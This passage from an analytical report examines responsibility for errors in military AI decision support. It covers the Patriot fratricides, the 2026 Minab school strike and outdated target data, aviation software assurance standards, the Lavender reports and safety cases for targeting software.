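The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and published a summary in 2005. It criticised the identification of friendly aircraft and the batteries' limited view of the air war. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Such trust might suit a defence against many incoming missiles, when people have no time to check each one, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

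With numbers like these, even a rare error matters. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the campaign alongside nine correct ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. An operator trained to trust every alarm would not be prepared for that many false ones.

In the F/A-18's case, the system may also have fired without a human decision to shoot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that a commander ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. A log showing the order and then the launch could suggest that the commander decided to shoot, so an investigator would also need to know which mode the system was in and whether the commander knew it.

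The Tornado case also shows why it rarely makes sense to give the machine's share as a percentage. The crew would not have fired if the computer had classified the track correctly. They would probably not have fired if the transponder had answered, and the aircraft would probably have survived if they had waited. Any one of these changes could have prevented the loss, so if investigators gave each factor full credit, the shares would add up to far more than 100 per cent. It is more useful to describe what the machine did wrong, what else had to go wrong for that to matter, and who could have changed it.

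### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school's building had once been part of the adjacent naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026) recorded at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reported three.

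Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials in March for a toll of at least 175, and CNN was still citing Iranian state media in July for 168 children and 14 adults. State media probably mistook the early total of 168 for a count of children, since the prosecutor later counted 120 pupils. Airwars' figure is the best supported because it is based on names that researchers checked against several sources.

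### March: outdated data and human error

By 11 March military investigators had preliminarily concluded that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had supplied a "target coding" that labelled the school a military building. Officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

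Several people should have had a chance to catch the error. Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what the DIA sends them, and intelligence officers are supposed to update old data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had updated the data, or whether the DIA held newer information.

The change to the building was visible from above. The New York Times found that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016. It also found that three public entrances had opened, the watchtowers had gone, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area on Google Earth from 2017. Reuters reported that the school had had an online presence for years, with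 dozens of photographs of its pupils.

Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data software were to blame. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and described it as a common human one. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list the US had compiled over decades. AI was mostly helping to identify unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither.

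Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. Staff who review targets in the last day or two before a strike can request computer vision software that looks for changes between images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The argument is a plausible case for using more AI, but it does not establish what the AI already in use did. A system that could have found the school if someone had asked may also have recommended the base without running such a check.

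Minab has a precedent from long before the current AI systems. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) also places Minab in a series of mistaken American strikes, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. These cases make it plausible that Minab could have happened without AI, though they cannot show that it would have.

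### June: the analyst's note

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarised a more specific account of the failure, published by the Los Angeles Times in June. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

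The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

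The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the school had been separate from the base for at least three years and its play area was already visible. The image should therefore have shown a school, so its age cannot fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at it closely, or the military label was older than the image and nobody questioned it.

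For this reason, a target's entry needs at least three dates: when the image was taken, when someone decided what the building was, and when someone last checked that decision. If a reviewer in 2024 confirmed only that the building was still standing, the database could display a recent review date beside a label from before 2016, and an officer would reasonably think the label was up to date. Repeated reviews can make a wrong label look more reliable if the reviewers never reconsider it.

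Keeping the note in a separate tool was a failure of provenance. The analyst had recorded and dated the doubt when there was no pressure to justify a strike. A field for dissent in the decision record would not have helped, because the dissent was in another system. For the warning to matter, the software would have had to attach it to the target number that planners saw in 2026.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked intelligence agencies to vet this one, which was optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

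### July: warnings bypassed and a review not ordered

In March it was still unclear why nobody had checked the intelligence. In July CNN's sources said that software had prompted senior commanders to check it and they had declined. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, recalls CNN's earlier report that commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

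If this account is right, the software gave correct advice on at least one point and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias. The account also weakens Albergotti's suggestion that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, because an alert about the information's age would have been a reason to doubt it.

The reports do not specify what the warnings looked like. An alert on the school's own entry would be strong evidence of carelessness. A general message that much of the Iranian list was old would be weaker evidence, because it would not show officers which entries to recheck first. If, for example, 900 of 1,000 targets carried the same alert, commanders could easily come to treat it as normal. If the software had also marked entries with a possible school or clinic nearby, they could have started by rechecking those.

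Even so, rechecking the first day's targets may have been feasible. If each of 1,000 targets took half an hour, the work would take 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 analysts. The New York Times reported that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. Half an hour is an assumption, and some sites would need far longer. But the base was a fixed target on a prewar list, so analysts could have begun before the first day.

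Cohen also reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third and final stage of battle damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The first two stages, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility.

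A US official offered CNN another explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to lead a separate investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. The general's findings reached Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Both explanations could be partly true, and no public evidence shows which matters more.

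The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the results. Commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake. The same tension between learning and assigning fault affects after-action reviews, but here the delay in sharing the results could have led to deaths while the campaign continued.

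### October: overreliance on AI

The official view of AI's role then seemed to change. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story from October, says the Pentagon's report found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI had contributed to the attack. Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not intend to release the report before the 3 November elections, and officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Bloomberg had earlier found that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible.

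The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since. On 17 November, two weeks after the elections, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) still assessed the strike's legality from the evidence available to outsiders. The government had not publicly accepted responsibility by mid-October, although the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

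The October account deserves some weight because it concerns a nearly finished investigation, whereas the March accounts came less than three weeks after the strike. But it comes from officials describing a document that nobody outside government can check, and "overreliance" could mean several things. Staff may have taken the software's recommendation to mean that someone had already verified the target. Or the command may have used AI to assemble targets faster than people could check them, which would be a decision about pace rather than a mistake about this building.

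Neither meaning contradicts the March accounts. The DIA could have mislabelled the school years before the military had the current AI tools, and staff in 2026 could still have relied too heavily on those tools when choosing targets. The claim that AI did not cause the error is about where the false label came from, while the claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike is about why nobody caught it.

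### Nominated, ranked or displayed

The public evidence makes it unlikely that AI first proposed the building as a target. The false label came from the DIA's existing data, and the building had been in the target system since at least 2019, several years before large language models entered the Maven Smart System. An older image-recognition model could in principle have supplied the label, but nobody has reported that, and the building's history as part of the base is a simpler explanation.

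Maven probably displayed the site or held its entry. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that agencies build "target databases" on Maven and that an entry may not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike. It is not clear how these databases relate to MIDB. If Maven copied the entry from MIDB, it would have reproduced the false label on a modern map without anyone reassessing the site.

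The main uncertainty is whether AI ranked the site. Maven can suggest targets and help staff prioritize them. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder said that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Lyngaas also reported for CNN that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The New York Times described a more limited role, in which Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. No public account establishes whether the base at Minab was among the suggested targets.

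According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors after news media documented damage to civilian sites among more than 13,000 targets. Even in a campaign this large, those errors would be evidence against AI only if they were more common among the targets it recommended than among the others, and nobody outside the military can make that comparison.

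Even if the logs showed that the software put the base near the top of the first day's list, the ranking may not have changed whether the US attacked it. Iran's navy was a top priority for President Trump, so planners might well have chosen a Revolutionary Guard naval base without the software.

AI could still have affected the timing of the attack, which mattered in Minab. Many parents told journalists that the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice that the school was closing. One teacher telephoned parents herself, and 14 of her 22 pupils left in time. She died with the other eight. An attack a few hours later would still have been a mistake, but it might have hit a nearly empty school. If AI brought the strike forward by even that much, it could have greatly increased the number of deaths without influencing the choice of target.

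### The records that would settle it

President Trump told Fox News in July that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. A few records could come close to settling the disputed points about AI. Apart from the target's own history, these records correspond to fields in the decision record.

| Question | Records needed | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI nominate the site? | The entry that first listed the building, with its date, its source, and the person or model that assigned the label | Points to the DIA's older data, not to AI |
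| Did AI rank it or recommend it for the first day? | The exact queries, model versions and settings, every ranked list, and the planners' own list before they saw the advice | None specific to Minab |
| Did the software merely display it? | The screens that staff saw, with any AI output marked as such | Maven reportedly holds target databases |
| Did anyone see how old the data were? | The dates of the image, the label and the last check as they appeared on the screen; who opened them; who dismissed the alert and why | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings, but nobody has said what the approving officer saw |
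| Could staff have seen the 2019 note? | The note, any link to the target's number, and a log of who opened it | The tool reportedly had no link to the official database |
| Did anyone ask software to look for changes? | The request, the two images compared and the result | Unclear |

The answer that AI "merely displayed" the site would be the hardest to prove, because investigators would have to show that AI did nothing else. They would need to check Maven's log against a separate one, such as the record of requests reaching the language model. For an age alert, the log would have to show that the alert appeared on the approving officer's screen before the strike was approved, not just that the system generated it.

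If the records did contain a ranking, investigators could rerun it with the building's label corrected to "school". If the site dropped off the list, the software had repeated the database's error. The fault would be more serious if the site stayed on the list, because the software would then be recommending a building labeled as a school in its own data.

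## How much evidence to require before use: the aviation model

The inquiries into the Vincennes, Patriot and Minab cases began after people had died. Civil aviation regulators decide in advance how much evidence a system needs, and require more when a failure could do more harm. Engineers have begun to adapt this approach to military AI, although it was designed for aircraft parts rather than for systems that advise officers.

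### Hazard severity and assurance levels

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list how each function could fail, such as by stopping altogether or giving a false reading that nobody notices, and judge the effect in each phase of flight. The severity of that effect sets a limit on how often the failure may happen. It also sets a design assurance level, from A to E, which determines how rigorously developers must work.

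| Severity | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Level | Failure-free hours needed to prove the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
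| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
| No safety effect | None | None | E | None |

The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number they acknowledged was arbitrary. Dividing the allowance equally among these conditions gives one in a billion flight hours for each.

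The target applies to a failure condition, such as losing all steering on landing, not to a piece of software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a computer chip will break, but software does not wear out, and its mistakes come from its design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that safety assessments do not quantify the reliability of software itself and instead rely on how developers built it.

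Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of the work.

Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a rule can change the result by itself. Suppose software should give a warning if an image is over two hours old and the target can drive away. Testers would try an old image of a truck, which should trigger the warning, then a new image of a truck and an old image of a bridge, which should not. If the programmer had left out the second condition, testers would see the mistake when the software gave a warning for the bridge.

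### Why testing cannot prove one failure in a billion hours

The last column of the table uses the same rule of three as the sampling of strike decisions. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without one. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the time to about 340 years, but every significant change to the software would restart the count. The test flights would also have to resemble real ones, including the rare combinations of weather and broken parts that cause accidents.

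A test of 3,000 hours takes about four months, so testing could provide enough evidence about minor failures. For serious failures, regulators have to rely mostly on evidence about the design and the development process. Redundancy is part of that evidence. If each of three computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. But if all three contain the same software mistake, they can all fail together once in 10,000 hours.

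Nobody can show that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails only once in a billion hours. Confidence in the method comes largely from decades of flying in which software built this way has seldom caused a crash, and a newcomer that adopts the objectives cannot rely on that record.

### What machine learning changes

A programmer can write a rule about the age of an image, but not one that picks out every rocket launcher in a photograph. A machine learning model learns its method from labelled examples, so developers cannot trace a requirement to a line of code. Testing every line is also less informative, because a trained network repeats the same few mathematical operations, and a single image can run nearly all of its code without showing how the model will handle the next image. Even a model that works as intended will get some cases wrong.

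EASA's answer is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on new data. Developers first define the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work, such as the light, terrain and type of sensor. They collect data covering those conditions and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing the model. They estimate how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data it learned from, and test it on noisy and other difficult inputs. After moving the model to the computer that will run it in service, they test it again. Once in use, the system should check that its inputs still fall within the domain and record data for later investigation.

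The choice of domain can matter a great deal. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives an example. It uses small neural networks that earlier researchers had trained on simulated camera images to estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centre line. A network trained on morning images had an error score of 2.3 on new morning images but 103 at night. One trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images scored between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. Its average over the four conditions is about 6.4, which would hide the much higher error at night.

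Learning assurance does not yet cover the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, because nobody had found adequate ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. Engineers can often assign a part a lower level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA ruled this out for machine learning.

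Paul and colleagues explore another route for level A, based on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards. Developers would have to show that the specified behaviour is what users need, that the product behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm. The runway system is hypothetical, and the report does not represent FAA policy.

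### The state of the rules

Civil aviation's rules for AI are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal was due to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

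In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next guidance for comment. The draft adds coverage of models that learn by trial and error and of automation that works with no person present.

The main technical standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. An August 2025 presentation of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, but the web page of the responsible EUROCAE working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. There is also little operating experience to draw on, since Stroeve and colleagues describe AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms as still in research and development.

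### Military aircraft and target recognition

EASA's rules do not cover military aircraft in Europe, which each country regulates for itself. Capdevila Llompart found in her 2023 master's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, that military work on certifying AI had fallen behind civil work. Two years later, she and her Airbus Defence and Space colleagues de Cacqueray and Ribas de Amaral tried out the draft civil standard on two hypothetical military systems and reported the results in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*.

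One system helps a tanker aircraft refuel others in flight by finding the receiving aircraft in camera images. An error could have minor safety effects, so the system gets level D. The other system runs on a drone, finds trucks, missile launchers and military bases in infrared images, and shows them to an operator who decides what to do. It gets level E, the level for systems whose failure has no effect on safety.

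De Cacqueray and colleagues do not explain exactly why they place the target system at level E, which is for failures with no safety effect. They may have reasoned that a person makes the decision, or they may have counted only dangers to the aircraft and the people near it. Either way, the death of a grocer whose truck the system mislabelled as a launcher would not count as a safety effect. They still recommend learning assurance for the target system because a poorly performing model could ruin a mission, but a supplier in a hurry could point out that level E does not require it.

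The sample data requirements are more demanding than the level suggests. The images must cover day, night and the transition between them, as well as five kinds of surroundings. Decoys must appear in 10 per cent of the images in most data sets and 40 per cent in the robustness test.

But in most sets, only 16 per cent of the images contain no target. The detector in the earlier testing example flagged 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other trucks. With the same error rates on this mixture, about 99 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 27 per cent in the district with few launchers. A test set with plenty of targets helps reveal what the model misses, but a command also needs one with the mixture it expects in the field.

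Because of secrecy, the armed forces may not tell a supplier where or how they will use the system, so the supplier may define the wrong domain and collect the wrong data. The enemy can also use decoys and infrared jammers, and new tactics can make the model out of date. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in training, generating artificial images, training the model against deception and updating it often. They acknowledge that the updates may have to come faster than the civil process allows. They make a reasonable case that developers could follow the civil process for military systems, but do not test whether a system developed that way would recognise more launchers or hit fewer civilians.

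### Software that only informs an operator

In aviation, the assurance level depends mainly on how bad a failure could be. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, the amount of checking developers must do depends on both the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has. The standard sorts software into five categories of control. The last column below applies when an accident could kill someone.

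| Control category | What the software does | Checking required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that calls for an immediate set response | Same as category 1 |
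| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that something or someone else must complete, or information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Same, but without analysis of the code |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information for a decision, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor gives safety-related information | None |

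A "rocket launcher" label seems to fit category 4, because nothing happens if the colonel ignores it. But the label also supports a critical decision, so an assessor could argue for category 3, provided the command has several independent ways to catch a mistake.

Software that warns of a school next to the target could belong in category 2 if orders require staff to stop the strike when the warning appears, because a missed warning could lead to deaths. The same screen can therefore show output from software in different categories, and the warnings may need more checking than the recommendations.

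Even category 4 requires more than level E. But the standard defines a mishap in terms of unintentional death, injury or damage. If a colonel deliberately destroys a truck after mistaking it for a launcher, a programme office could argue over whether that counts as a mishap. If the office decides that only accidents with the equipment count, targeting software could end up in category 5.

### The argument that advice needs less assurance

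The lower categories reflect a common argument about decision support:

1. Advice harms nobody until a person acts on it.
2. Before acting, that person examines the advice.
3. The examination catches most of the wrong advice.
4. So the software's mistakes seldom cause harm, and the software needs less evidence than a machine that acts by itself.

Aviation regulators treat a misleading artificial horizon on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic. The instrument, which shows whether the aircraft is level, cannot kill anyone by itself, but pilots in cloud have little choice except to believe it. The same could apply to a label on a screen when a colonel has eight minutes to decide and no other source of information.

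People may examine the advice in some headquarters but not in others. In the sample decision record, the colonel spent 12 seconds on a summary page and never opened the video. Checking the labels also will not reveal a launcher that the software left unmarked.

The third premise mostly determines how much assurance the software can do without. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these, the errors that get through will amount to 1 per cent of all recommendations. If they catch one in ten, the figure is 9 per cent, little better than with no review. Safety assessors should give human review credit only to the extent that someone has measured how many errors it catches.

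Planting known errors in an exercise would measure how often reviewers miss them. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row to support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 per cent.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious mistakes but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They miss 4 + 18 = 22 of the 100. An exercise that planted only obvious mistakes would give a miss rate of 5 per cent, when the true rate was 22 per cent. Subtle mistakes are likely to be common in targeting, because a truck that looks enough like a launcher for the model to misclassify it may fool an analyst too.

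Boeing made a similar mistake in assessing the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could automatically push the nose down. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure that could trigger the software, or the alerts that failure would cause. In two crashes that killed 346 people, the pilots faced several alerts at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

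Current aviation work gives credit for human review on stricter terms. In a paper for a conference of regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the evidence should match the risk. EASA adds that merely putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Paul and colleagues assumed level A for their runway system both with a pilot who could override it and with no pilot, because a failure could be catastrophic either way.

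EASA separately grades how much an AI system does by itself. Level 1 covers systems that inform or assist people, and Level 2 begins when the system carries out actions. A version of Maven that completes the link to a weapon once a soldier taps "approve" would probably be Level 2. These grades help determine which requirements for human-AI interaction apply. They do not replace the assurance level, so the label "decision support" would not by itself make a system low-risk.

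A command can still justify giving some credit for human review. The West Point cadets switched to the wrong answer in only about 8 per cent of the easier rounds in which the AI gave bad advice. Demanding level A evidence for every map label would also keep useful software away from staff who make mistakes of their own. A command could reasonably accept a weaker model for a staff with plenty of time and a separate source of information. It would have to withdraw that permission, or find more evidence about the model, when the pace rose to 1,000 targets a day.

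### Lavender

The best-known report of an army accepting a targeting system after a brief check concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that allegedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the report in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. About two weeks in, the army reportedly authorised wide use of the system's lists after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas.

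The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the sources are right, the sample was real evidence, because staff chose it at random and checked it by hand. The public knows less than that about the testing of many systems. If the sample contained 300 people and 270 were correct matches, the true rate of correct matches was probably between 86 and 93 per cent. Among 37,000 people, that implies between about 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names. Not all of them would have been attacked, because the 37,000 includes everyone the system marked, whether or not the army struck them.

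The 90 per cent figure is also only the share of marked people whom analysts judged to belong to Hamas, and those analysts may have relied on some of the same faulty intelligence as the system. Membership does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because an organisation that governs a territory also employs people in civilian jobs. Abraham's sources also said that the number of names rose and fell with how broadly the army defined an operative, so a sample taken under a strict definition does not establish the accuracy of a list made under a looser one.

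Aviation engineers would have rated a wrongful killing as catastrophic and set a tolerable error rate before asking whether the evidence showed that the system met it. Nothing in Abraham's account suggests that anyone in the army had set a limit before seeing the 90 per cent figure.

The other 10 per cent might have been acceptable if later checks removed most of those errors, but the two accounts of the checks conflict. Sources told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. Such a check might catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not a man with a militant's name. It would count for almost nothing as a safeguard, though the review procedure the army described could have counted for a great deal.

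Records of what analysts rejected would help decide between them. Suppose analysts examined 1,000 names, of which 100 were wrong. If they rejected only ten, at least 90 of the wrong names got through. If they rejected 150, the review may have worked well, though someone would still have to check which names they rejected. The army has not published such figures.

### What the aviation model presupposes

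Aviation's failure rates are useful because aircraft systems operate in fairly stable surroundings, their operations mostly repeat, investigators can usually find out what happened, and hardly anyone is trying to make the systems fail. The general objection to applying the model to military AI is that most of these conditions don't hold in war.

Decision support comes closest to meeting the repetition condition. A large campaign can produce hundreds of targeting decisions a day, so a command has plenty of cases to count. But these cases may be less alike than they look, since a fixed naval base and a moving truck raise different questions.

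Military decision support is much less stable than aviation, because the software, its settings, the staff and the area of operations can all change within a month. Its outcomes are also often unknown. When an airliner fails to arrive, there is an investigation, but a wrongly chosen target may be recorded only as an unidentified wreck.

An enemy can make a calculated failure rate wrong. Suppose a detector misses one launcher in 1,000 because of an unusual pattern of shadows. That is an excellent record if the pattern occurs only by chance, but an enemy who discovers it could paint it on every launcher, and the detector might then miss them all. No amount of testing on ordinary launchers would have predicted this.

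How well the aviation model fits also depends on the kind of advice. Software that forecasts how many shells a battery will need meets the conditions fairly well, because the battery soon learns how many it fired and an enemy would find it hard to control the forecast's errors. Software that nominates people for attack meets them badly, because others may never learn whether someone killed in an attack was a militant, and the people harmed by a mistake have no way to report it.

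In one respect, though, decision support is easier to test than an aircraft, because few people expect advice on targets to be wrong only once in a billion cases. A command willing to accept one wrong recommendation in 1,000 would need about 3,000 correct ones in a row to support that figure. Exercises could provide that many, but it would be hard to make their decoys and pace resemble those of the next war.

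## Safety cases for decision support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The people responsible for the system write it to explain why the evidence should convince a commander, whereas an assurance level only sets how much evidence developers must gather. British industries have used safety cases for decades, and several groups now propose them for AI.

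### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this detector is good enough to help analysts in this district". The evidence might be a test in which the detector flagged 90 of 100 launchers. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Here, it would have to show that the test images resemble the district's vehicles and terrain, and that analysts will catch enough of the detector's mistakes.

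The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, says that engineers often concentrate on the evidence and neglect the argument, which leaves readers to guess what a thick test report proves. The manual compares the owner of a safety case to a lawyer addressing a jury, except that nobody presumes the system innocent, so the owner has to prove that it is safe.

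In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced licences that required safety cases at every phase. Safety cases spread after a 1974 law set general safety goals for employers in place of detailed rules for each industry. They became compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant better than any rule-writer, so they should find the dangers and show how they control them. The nuclear industry is now working out how to treat AI. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) includes a risk model that covers the system's autonomy and the consequences of failure.

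Airlines, manufacturers and maintenance companies each argue for the safety of their own part of commercial flying. According to the Military Aviation Authority, separate arguments work because airliners fly in stable and well-understood conditions. The armed forces combine the arguments into one safety case for each use because military aircraft do not fly in such conditions. Decision support resembles military flying, since the same map software can help one headquarters move fuel and another choose targets.

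### The British air system safety case

The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* requires a safety case for aircraft on the UK military register, except some lower-risk drones. Each case has one owner at a time. During development, the owner is the official accountable for the whole programme. Before the aircraft enters regular service, ownership passes to an operating duty holder, a senior officer who answers for the risk to life. Contractors that fly military aircraft appoint an equivalent manager. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own case.

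The owner must show that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely, within a clearly defined context. Every risk to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which broadly means that reducing it further would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit. The safety case covers training, staffing and supplies as well as equipment, and it must explicitly address human factors.

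The owner formally reviews the case at least once every 12 months and when a new duty holder takes over. An earlier review should follow events such as a change in the operating context, a major design change, an accident or the wider industry's adoption of a new safety technique.

If the same rules applied to the Maven Smart System, each command would need its own safety case, owned by one of its officers instead of the supplier. A command that used the software to select targets could not rely on the approval given to a command that used it to plan deliveries.

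The current rule may not apply to targeting software. It covers aircraft and the ground systems vital to their safe operation, and a drone can fly safely while its crew attacks the wrong target.

### A small case about the age of target data

Suppose a command claims that no site now in civilian use reaches a strike list unless a person has been shown the age of its data. The claim is meant to cover sites like the school in Minab. To meet it, the command has to show the age of the data for every site, because the safeguard is needed only when the command does not know which sites are in civilian use.

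The Minab strike showed that each entry needs the dates of the image, the label and the last check of the label. The claim then depends on four subclaims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every entry in the target database has three true dates | Auditors compare a random sample of entries with the original images and analysts' notes | A routine review updated the last date although nobody reconsidered what the building was |
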